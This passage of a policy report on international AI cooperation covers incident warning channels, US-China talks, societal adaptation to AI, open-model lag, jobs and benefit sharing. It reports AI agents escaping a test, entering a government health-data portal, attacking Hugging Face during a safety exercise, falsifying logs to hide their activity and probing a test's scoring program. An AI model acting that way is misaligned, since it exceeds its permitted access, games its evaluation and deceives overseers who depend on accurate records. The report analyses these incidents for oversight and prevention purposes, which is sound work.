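The entries on missing logs and the unknown cause matter as much as the rest, because an official who felt obliged to fill every gap would either wait too long or guess. The sender leaves out how the agent escaped from its test, since B doesn't need this to search the hospital's network.

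### The 84 days in the Medicare case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia learned of it 84 days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of the intrusion | 44–74 |
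| 10 September | Australia learns of it | 84 |

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover the intrusion, and Australia learned of it another 10 to 40 days later. Under the 48-hour rule suggested above, Australia would have learned of the intrusion 8 to 38 days sooner, but still 46 to 76 days after it happened.

Earlier detection would have saved more time. If OpenAI had found the intrusion within a week and the same rule had applied, Australia would have known by the ninth day. A company that monitors its agents poorly will find fewer incidents to report, so a reporting rule also needs to require monitoring. For example, it could require developers to check their agents' outside connections every day and compare them with the list of sites each agent has permission to use.

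The portal's operator can also help, because a visit from an unfamiliar program leaves traces in its access logs. A developer that knows which country its agent has entered could warn that country directly rather than through its own government. Frontier developers could warn Australia this way through the incident reports it now proposes to require from them. Direct reporting is quicker, but it works only for countries the developer already knows are affected, so its home government still has to warn everyone else who runs similar systems.

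### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, a company whose servers hold models and data from developers worldwide, was harder to report because nobody saw all of it. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites.

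In the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's discovery, Hugging Face could have described the intrusion but not named its source. If the victim had been a Chinese company and the Chinese government had traced the traffic to American servers, officials might reasonably have suspected an American intelligence agency. A paper from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, but no victim could have inferred that from the traffic.

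The victim, the developer and the company that hosts the servers should each be able to send a first notice, and sending one should not count as an admission of responsibility. Investigators also need records that the AI agents couldn't alter, such as the hosting company's network data, because a falsified log could otherwise end up in an official warning.

### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

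After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, and it took effect in October. A country must notify others "forthwith" if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, add details as it learns them, and answer requests for more. Each party must name a contact point, and the International Atomic Energy Agency relays the information. Countries may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

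The convention has not stopped governments from concealing accidents. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied any accident at its reprocessing plant there, and no country sent a warning. The amounts in Europe were too small to endanger health, so the convention may not have required one. But its vague threshold let each government decide for itself whether to send one, which is a good argument for a list of questions like the one above.

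The health regulations are more precise, giving a country 48 hours to assess an urgent event and 24 more to notify the WHO if the event meets the threshold. The WHO can also ask a government whether news reports or tips are true. On 1 January 2020 it asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Chinese officials provided information two days later, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. Neither treaty penalizes a government for failing to provide information.

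Both treaties work partly because outsiders can detect what a government hides. Instruments abroad can detect fallout, and any well-equipped laboratory can identify a virus from an infected traveller. An AI agent, by contrast, may leave only a few lines in a private company's logs. Officials also know where reactors are and can forecast where the wind will carry fallout, whereas an agent can reach any country with the same vulnerable software within minutes.

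No AI body has a right like the WHO's to ask governments about suspected incidents, either. The scientists who called for a register of containment failures proposed a similar right. Until such a body exists, partner governments could include this right in their own agreement. If one asked a specific question about a suspected incident, the other would have to reply within 24 hours, even if only to say that it was still checking.

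### Fear of exposure and blame

A country that reports an incident can suffer for it. South Africa notified the WHO of the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa, and the South African government complained that the world was punishing it for good science. AI developers and their governments have similar worries. A developer's rivals may use the report to win customers, and its government may fear that the report will show foreign hackers where the country's companies are weak.

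A hypothetical example shows how such fears affect the decision. Suppose reporting an incident does a country 2 points of harm through embarrassment, while concealing it does 8 points of harm if others find out and none if they don't. Reporting makes sense only if the chance of discovery is above 25%. If partners promise not to use prompt reports against one another and this halves the harm from reporting, the threshold falls to 12.5%. Better detection also strengthens the case for reporting by raising the chance of discovery.

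Under international civil aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, and courts deal with liability separately. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have also sent confidential reports of near misses since 1976 to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names before it shares the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents don't qualify.

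A similar system for AI could cover near misses, such as when an agent finds a gap in its test environment but staff stop it before it gets out. Near misses are likely to be more common than serious incidents, so developers could learn from them sooner. A trusted institute could collect the reports and publish the type of fault and the repair, but not the company's name or the method of escape. A company should lose the protection if it repeatedly reports the same fault without fixing it. Few of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment have anything in place on which to build such a system.

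A government that fears exposing weaknesses through a warning can withhold details of how the AI escaped until the developer has fixed the flaw, as with unrepaired software vulnerabilities. The receiving government may still want to know whether its own laboratories have the same flaw, and the sender could answer that privately, in general terms.

Promises about blame also have limits. Patients whose records an agent has exposed should still be able to sue, and no government can promise favorable press coverage. A rival may also break its promise and secretly pass the information to its intelligence services. It is safest to assume that a rival will use whatever it receives, which is another reason to keep the first notice short.

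### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers in November 2023, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. The presidents authorised a meeting of officials, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. In public, the US government called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese government called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

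Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. He also thinks they found extreme risks too abstract because China was focused on using AI in its economy. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) puts more weight on who attended the talks, and recommends pairing senior officials with genuine technical experts. It also recommends keeping export controls off the agenda. A channel for incident warnings fits this advice, since it limits nobody's capabilities and engineers can work out most of the details.

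Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, after months of reported Chinese resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The agreement is narrower than a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A president could make the final decision personally and still rely on an AI system to judge whether missiles were approaching.

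Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent praised the model as a step that would keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. But its ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments, and officials quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry spoke about the plan on 19 May. Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue.

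Bessent then became the main American negotiator for the channel. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The two governments announced the result in different words. The American column below follows the White House fact sheet as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese column follows Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

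| | White House | Chinese release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

The White House added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese release used the ordinary term. Outside the Trump administration, "super intelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human. In a crisis, an official who wanted to avoid reporting a breach could argue that an ordinary agent doesn't qualify. A shared definition of an incident would prevent this, but the White House did not provide one. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"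 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would help prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. The channel would cover serious incidents involving either country's models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that Bessent gave no starting date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert.

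Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, while the United States had not yet published its own when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* appeared. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them.

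The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but the report rests on his description in a television interview. "Involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching a system on. None of these accounts mentions a session of the new dialogue in Shenzhen or the opening of the channel.

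This is a modest record for three years of diplomacy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that the US-China relationship allows. The United States has done most of the drafting. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, China has not published a clear agenda, so Washington has shaped many of the proposed topics. Negotiators could ask Beijing to write the first definition of an incident, which would show what kinds of incidents China wants to hear about.

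The channel also has to keep working when the two governments are in a dispute over something else. In February 2023, after American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a line for such emergencies. An AI channel between technical duty officers might stay open longer than one between ministers, because answering it would not look like a political concession. The two governments could start with a monthly test call and an exchange of notes on past incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. If one side stopped answering the test calls, the other would at least find out before it had something urgent to report.

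## Preparing societies together

A government can do little with a warning if its hospitals, schools and benefit offices are unprepared. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats such preparation as separate from controlling AI itself. Societal adaptation reduces the harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given, much as a sea wall limits flood damage without cutting emissions.

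The main argument for adaptation is that controls on developers address less of the danger as AI gets cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules that cover a handful of large developers will eventually miss many small ones. Adaptation also interferes less with legitimate uses. A filter that blocks questions about viruses hinders medical students as well as terrorists, whereas better ventilation in hospitals slows the spread of a virus without restricting anyone.

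### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a chain of events in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or less attractive, defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

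One of their examples is an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure. For instance, a gang might try to lock a hospital's records and demand a ransom.

| Step | What the country does itself | What other countries can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid | Prosecute gangs; keep staff contact details off the web | Trace and extradite suspects |
| Defend | Repair flaws; train staff to spot fake emails | Pass on signs of the same intrusion elsewhere |
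| Remedy | Keep backups and paper forms; rehearse working without computers | Send specialists and equipment; take patients near the border |

The effects of the three steps multiply. Suppose gangs make 100 attempts a year on a country's hospitals, one in five succeeds, and each success closes an emergency department for ten days. The country loses 200 days of emergency care. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 75, defence cuts the success rate to one in ten, and remedy cuts each closure to four days, the loss falls to 30 days. Remedy alone, the most effective of the three in this example, would cut the loss only to 80 days.

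Punishment belongs under avoidance, although it comes after the crime, because it mainly deters future gangs. A ministry whose only remedy was prosecution would have no help to offer the patients.

The framework also works when there is no attacker. Bernardi and colleagues apply it to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems seem cheaper or better. Avoidance means limiting automation in high-stakes work until a system has proved trustworthy. Defence means requiring a person to approve important decisions, and remedy means taking a harmful system out of use. Replacing the system requires people who can still do the work, so a tax office that automates its appeals should keep some staff deciding cases by hand.

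Bernardi and colleagues intend the framework to help people think of measures, and they make no claim about how well any particular measure works. They recommend repeatedly assessing the risks, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result.

### What other countries can add

Although most adaptation is domestic, partners can supply things that a country lacks or can't produce efficiently alone.

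Sharing data is the easiest way for countries to prepare together. The OECD collects AI incidents from news reports around the world, and the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses this data to show that reported incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Part of that rise must come from journalists' growing interest in AI, and a country whose newspapers rarely cover AI will look safer than it is. Health ministries could learn more by exchanging a few figures, such as how many hospitals lost access to their records and how long each took to recover.

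Pooled insurance is harder to arrange. Caribbean governments set up a catastrophe insurance fund in 2007 that pays a member automatically when a storm or earthquake reaches an agreed strength. Haiti received nearly $8 million about two weeks after its 2010 earthquake. A similar fund for cyberattacks could pay a country when an agreed share of its hospitals lost their records for more than two days. It shouldn't require proof that the attackers used AI, because that could take months to establish.

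But insurance depends on members suffering losses at different times. Suppose ten countries each have a 5% chance a year of losing $100 million, and together they keep a reserve of $200 million. If the losses are independent, the reserve falls short in only about 1.2% of years. If all ten run the same vulnerable software and attackers strike them together, they have a 5% chance a year of losing $1 billion, and the reserve covers only a fifth of that loss. An AI insurance pool would therefore need an outside guarantee or a larger reserve than the Caribbean one for the same expected losses. Members that use different software would strengthen the pool.

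Direct help matters most for poorer states. In April 2022 a ransomware gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, and the new president declared a national emergency the next month. In 2023 the United States gave the country $25 million to strengthen its cyber defences. Donors find it easier to give money after a highly visible disaster, but the same money would probably have done more good before the attack.

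Neighbouring countries can also help one another recover. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal in April 2025, electricity from France and Morocco helped to restart the Spanish grid. AI did not cause the blackout, but recovering from an attack on a grid would require the same cross-border power lines and contacts between operators.

### How much time there is to adapt

Adaptation time is the time between a capability appearing in the best models and becoming available to almost anyone. Researchers usually estimate it from the lag between closed and open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two open models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released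 from January to September 2025.

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, Epoch took the best open model on each day and found the most recent record-holding closed model that was not significantly better on an index of many benchmarks. The test is lenient because the open model needed to win only 5% of the resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model to have an outright higher score, the lag grew to six months.

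AISI tested models on 70 short cyber tasks as well as its simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step company network, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models before attackers have an equivalent without safeguards. How much defenders can do in that time depends on the defensive measure. A British government service scans 6,000 public bodies for security flaws, alerts those affected and follows up until they act. It cut the median time to fix flaws in the internet's address system from 50 days to 8, and other flaws from 53 days to 32, according to the UK government's *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%*. The government committed in January 2025 to building the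 service and published these results in February 2026.

| Task | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Fix an address-system flaw in a British public body, after an alert | 8 days (median) |
| Fix another kind of flaw in such a body, after an alert | 32 days (median) |
| Build the British monitoring service and show results | About 13 months |
| Revise England's school curriculum | About 50 months |

The last row runs from the start of England's curriculum review in July 2024 to September 2028, when schools are due to begin teaching the new version. A single repair takes much less time than a lag of four to seven months, but building the service that speeds up repairs takes longer than the lag, and the curriculum takes at least seven times as long. Governments therefore have to start slow measures before they know exactly which capability they are preparing for. A curriculum that teaches children to check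 a source will stay useful longer than one that teaches them to spot this year's fake videos.

The medians also don't show how long the slowest organisations take, which matters because an attacker needs only one exposed organisation. If bodies repaired flaws at a constant rate with a median of 32 days, about 7% of the flaws would remain after four months. If all 6,000 British bodies had the same flaw, roughly 450 would still be exposed at that point.

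Other organisations are slower. Verizon, an American telecoms company, studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before. An official American list records flaws that attackers already exploit, and the organisations had fully repaired only 26% of these, down from 38%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so AI does not explain the decline.

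However, AI has made slow patching more dangerous. Anthropic gave its Mythos model 21 recent patches to the core of Windows, and the model worked out how to crash the system in 18 cases. It built eight complete exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Installing a patch takes longer than that, partly because staff have to test it first and may need to take a system out of service.

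### Why the lag is only a rough guide

Estimates of the lag vary with the test. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch's four-month estimate to nearly eight. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their makers tune them more closely to the public ones. For cybersecurity alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives Epoch's October estimate as six to seven months.

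The lag can also differ between skills within one field. When the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A lag measured in cybersecurity can't be used to estimate the lag in biology, and AISI warns against using its figures that way. AISI also declines to predict how soon open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

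Cost also limits how many people can use a capability. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it compared, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which also got less far.

Some attackers face no lag because they steal a closed model or get around its safeguards instead of waiting for an open one. Others may face a lag longer than estimated, because downloading a model doesn't give them the skill or equipment to use it.

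In October, Epoch researchers used the open model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes in the program's code but had not yet sent them to users, so users could not have protected themselves by patching faster. Only the developers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

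A government could plan on having four months, the low end of the range, to deal with a new cyber capability, because being ready early does little harm if an attack comes later.

### Young workers and the evidence on jobs

Disruption at work unfolds more slowly and less visibly than a cyberattack. The World Internet Conference lists employment and education among the areas where AI's effects build up gradually, and recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment. Monitoring is difficult because researchers still disagree about whether AI is already causing job losses.

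The best-known evidence concerns people at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University use records from ADP, which runs the payroll for millions of American workers. They sort occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compare changes in employment across them, accounting for how each company is doing overall. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

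The 19% gap measures employment in exposed occupations relative to the others, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. The gap would be 19% if, for example, employment fell from 100 to 93 in exposed occupations and rose from 100 to 115 in the others.

Remote work could explain part of the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also jobs people can do from home, and beginners learn less when their colleagues are elsewhere. Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company and found that those who sat near their teammates received more comments on their code. Companies may have stopped hiring beginners because they couldn't train them remotely. Controlling for how well each company is doing doesn't rule out this explanation, since one company may employ both remote programmers and warehouse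 staff.

Danish data show much less change. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. They ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2% in the two years after ChatGPT came out. Their study doesn't contradict the American one, because it covers models much weaker than today's and workers of all ages, whose average could barely move even if beginners lost out badly.

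### What comparable statistics would add

International statistics could help to separate these explanations, which is hard to do with data from one country. American employers, for example, faced rising interest rates from 2022 and a tax change that made software development more expensive, both at about the time ChatGPT appeared. If AI is the main cause, the gap for young workers should be larger in countries where firms adopted it sooner. If remote work is the cause, the gap should be larger where remote work is more common, even if few firms there use AI.

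Existing global figures don't answer this question because they measure exposure, meaning how far AI could do or change a job's tasks, rather than how many people will lose work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that one in four workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and that 3.3% were in the most exposed group. The two organizations used different methods, so a government could cite whichever figure supported its position.

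Ten countries could learn more from a shared monthly table showing employment and new hires by age and occupation, the share of firms using AI, and the share of staff working from home. Data on new hires are essential because a firm can stop recruiting beginners without dismissing anyone.

Developers also have evidence, since they know what people use their models for. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, several of them made a voluntary commitment to publish aggregated findings on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and skills. These findings would be more useful to statistical offices if the companies used the same list of occupations and reported each country separately.

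### Retraining and income support

It is easier to announce a retraining programme than to choose which skills it should teach. In January 2026 the IMF reported that about one in ten job advertisements in rich countries asked for at least one new skill, compared with one in twenty in emerging economies. Such data show what employers want now, but if models keep improving quickly, a two-year course could prepare people for tasks that AI will do by the time they finish. Short courses with a job offer at the end are a safer use of public money, and countries could compare their results by counting how many participants were in work a year later.

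The European Union already has a shared fund for displaced workers, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund. It helps pay for training and job searches when a large employer or group of employers lays off workers, normally at least 200. Since 2021 it has also covered layoffs caused by automation. But the Stanford findings suggest a harm that the fund would miss, because graduates who are never hired can't be laid off. A fund for the effects of AI would also need a trigger based on youth employment in a region or occupation.

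Income support is a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it acts after people have lost their work. They note that compensation could in principle exceed the lost wages. They also warn that major labour market disruption could cause instability that is harder to manage than the early stages of automation, which is a reason to have payments ready beforehand.

Togo showed in April 2020 that a poor country can pay people quickly. Soon after imposing pandemic restrictions, its government launched a cash programme for informal workers that reached hundreds of thousands of people. It checked applicants against a recent voter register and sent the money to their mobile phones. The programme would have taken far longer if the register and the mobile payment network had not already existed. Donors who want to help poorer states prepare for job losses from AI could pay for such systems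 now. The systems would be useful in a flood or an epidemic even if AI destroyed few jobs.

### Sharing access, skills and money

Some countries may be harmed by AI and receive few of its profits. A call centre in Manila could close because of a model trained in California, whose owner pays most of its tax in the United States. International benefit sharing is meant to correct this by giving other countries access to AI, the means to build it, or money.

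| What is shared | What the recipient gains | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to hosted models | Immediate use at little cost | The supplier or its government can withdraw it |
| Computing power | The ability to adapt and run models at home | Chips age quickly and need cheap electricity |
| Training for officials | Better purchasing, regulation and testing | Companies hire the trained staff away |
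| Money | Freedom to choose | Donors may stop paying |

The New Delhi summit gave this subject more attention than earlier summits did. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration. That breadth of support was an achievement after the split in Paris. A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI supports wider access to the basic resources for building and using it, and other initiatives cover scientific cooperation and retraining. All of these are voluntary, and the declaration doesn't oblige any country to provide a specific amount of money or computing power.

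The United Nations has worked on AI capacity-building since July 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on the subject. UNESCO, its education and science agency, offers a method for assessing how ready a country is for AI. In New Delhi, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with skills, data and computing power. Divided equally among 120 countries, that would be $25 million each, about a third of what Britain spends on AISI in a year. The money would go further if groups of neighbouring states shared a computing centre and a team of evaluators. Contributions would be voluntary, so each rich country would have an incentive to let others pay.

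A tax would be more dependable than donations, but governments have found it hard to agree even on taxing ordinary multinational companies. In January 2026 the countries that negotiate tax rules through the OECD agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the 15% global minimum tax. Negotiations on a UN tax convention are due to finish in 2027 and cover a protocol on cross-border services, which could apply to sales of AI. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025.

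The design of a tax also determines who benefits. The UN's model tax treaty has suggested letting a country charge 3% or 4% on payments to foreign suppliers of automated digital services. A country that bought $200 million of AI services a year would collect $8 million at the higher rate. Such a tax needs no global fund, but it raises the least money in the poorest countries, which buy the least AI. Suppliers may also pass it on to customers. A levy in the countries where AI companies earn their profits could direct money according to need, if those countries agreed to give it away.

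Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a voluntary alternative in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Companies would promise to give away part of any future profits that amounted to a substantial share of the world economy. If the clause took 20% of a company's annual profits above 1% of world output, or roughly $1.2 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion would give away $160 billion. No company has ever come near such profits, so signing costs little today and agreement is easier. For the same reason, the clause would do nothing for a country that lost its call centres next year. A company that did earn so much might also have the power to break its promise, unless its home government had made the promise enforceable.

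### Dangerous capability and dependence

A model that helps a ministry find flaws in its payment system can also find flaws in someone else's. Wider access could therefore help attackers, or governments that want to spy on their opponents.

In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He is right about hospitals, most of which have no one who could use such a model. A national response team could use it for them, so shared access should start with these teams.

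The danger also depends on what is shared. Most of what poorer countries want from AI, such as translation, tutoring and help with medical records, doesn't require advanced hacking skills or detailed knowledge of pathogens. A supplier can offer these services widely through a hosted model, while limiting riskier functions to a few named institutions and recording their use. Exported chips are harder to supervise than a hosted model. Withholding everything would gain little time if an open model can do the same work within months.

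The objection about dependence is stronger. A country whose clinics rely on a donated American model could lose access to it in a trade dispute, and one that accepts Chinese equipment may face a different kind of pressure. Teachers and doctors may stop practising skills that the software has taken over. Free services can also drive local companies out of business, and the supplier can then raise its price.

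Recipients can reduce these dangers by insisting on several months' notice before a supplier withdraws, keeping their data in a format that other models can use, and having a smaller open model in reserve. They should switch to the reserve model for a week each year to test it. Part of any aid should pay local staff to run and repair the system, with a set date for them to take over from the donor. Some dependence will remain, as it does for countries that import all their medicines. Refusing help for that reason would leave a poor country just as exposed to attacks and less able to defend itself.

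### Testing preparations before a crisis

Plans are a poor guide to how a country will perform in a crisis. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the United Kingdom second for epidemic preparedness, but both had high death rates from Covid-19. The index measured laboratories, laws and plans, all of which matter, but it couldn't measure whether leaders would use them well.

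In October 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Many of the weaknesses they found remained when Covid-19 arrived just over three years later. Every weakness that an exercise exposes therefore needs a named official, a budget and a date for a second test, and a parliament can ask for a list of these weaknesses and the plans to fix them. The World Internet Conference found that learning from incidents was among the weakest areas in the 24 countries it covered.

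For the hospital attack, a useful exercise would cut one hospital off from its network for a day, without warning most of the staff and with a second team ready to protect patients. Observers would time how long the staff took to notice, switch to paper, reach the national response team and restore records from a backup. A discussion around a table costs less and tests who calls whom, but it wouldn't uncover an empty backup. Even if ten hospitals all pass, the true failure rate among similar hospitals could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

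Income support needs its own trial. A government could send a small payment to 1,000 randomly chosen people in an exposed occupation and count how many received it within two weeks. The payment would probably miss some people without bank accounts or formal contracts, who would need the money most.

Neighbouring countries can run some exercises together. Since 2010, a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia has organised Locked Shields, in which national teams defend the networks of an imaginary country against live attacks. An AI version could use the lag between closed and open models. The attacking team would use the newest closed model, under supervision and on simulated networks, while the defenders would use whatever they have at home. If the defenders lost, they would have perhaps four to seven months to repair the weaknesses before attackers could download an open model of similar ability.

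## Combining the forms and deciding what to start first

A hospital defending itself against the newest model relies on almost every form of cooperation. Someone has to test the model, agree on what counts as a break-in, warn the hospital and keep patients safe while its computers are down. A government that neglects one of these tasks will get less from the others.

### How the forms depend on one another

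The July attack on Hugging Face shows how one form of cooperation can use the results of another. The agents falsified logs, so researchers could develop logs that an agent can't alter. Testers could check a developer's logs by telling an agent to try to change them, and a standard could require developers to pass that test. Under the standard, any successful change to a protected log would count as an incident. Researchers could use reports of these incidents to find where their method fails. In the meantime, a hospital with good backups would suffer less from attacks that weren't prevented.

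The World Internet Conference recommends a similar cycle, in which governments and developers use test results to correct how they deploy models, and use lessons from incidents to improve tests and standards.

| Form | What it needs from the others | What it can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint safety research | Incident reports that show which failures matter; standards that lead developers to use the results | Produce methods and train specialists |
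| Joint testing | Research on tests that models can't recognise; misuse rules on what to keep secret | Find flaws in one model and tell its developer |
| Misuse prevention | Tests that show which models help attackers; reports of intrusions and refused orders | Screen DNA orders and repair software |
| Alignment standards | Tests to cite; incidents that show which clauses failed | Require records and name who is responsible |
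| Incident warning | A shared definition of an incident; organisations able to act on a warning | Connect two duty officers by telephone |
| Societal adaptation | Tests and warnings that show what is coming | Provide backups, paper forms and payment systems |

Some forms of cooperation depend more on the others. A standard for how a model behaves is useless without a test, but two duty officers can exchange useful warnings before their governments have agreed on perfect definitions. Societal adaptation depends least on the other forms. A government can therefore start with backups, DNA screening and a contact point while researchers work on the tests that behavioural standards need.

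Work on one measure can be wasted if another it depends on is missing. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. But according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the order doesn't mention testing and gives NIST, the parent agency of the American testing centre, only a consultative role. The centre has its own agreements with developers, so it may test the same models anyway. If it doesn't, the government will have up to 30 days' access to a model but nobody assigned to examine it.

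Incompatible definitions cause a similar problem. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker from Latin America and the Caribbean said that countries can't responsibly transfer or evaluate an AI system for health care if they define risks differently or can't use each other's audit results. New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. This suggests that governments can agree on definitions when they want to, although two American states have much more in common than most countries do.

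### Competition for experts and diplomats

The forms also need the same people. A biologist who understands AI models could write test questions, advise on DNA screening, review a draft standard or assess an urgent warning. If each job took 40% of her time, she could do only two of them. Her ministry should give her the work nobody else can do, probably the test questions, and adapt screening rules another country has already written.

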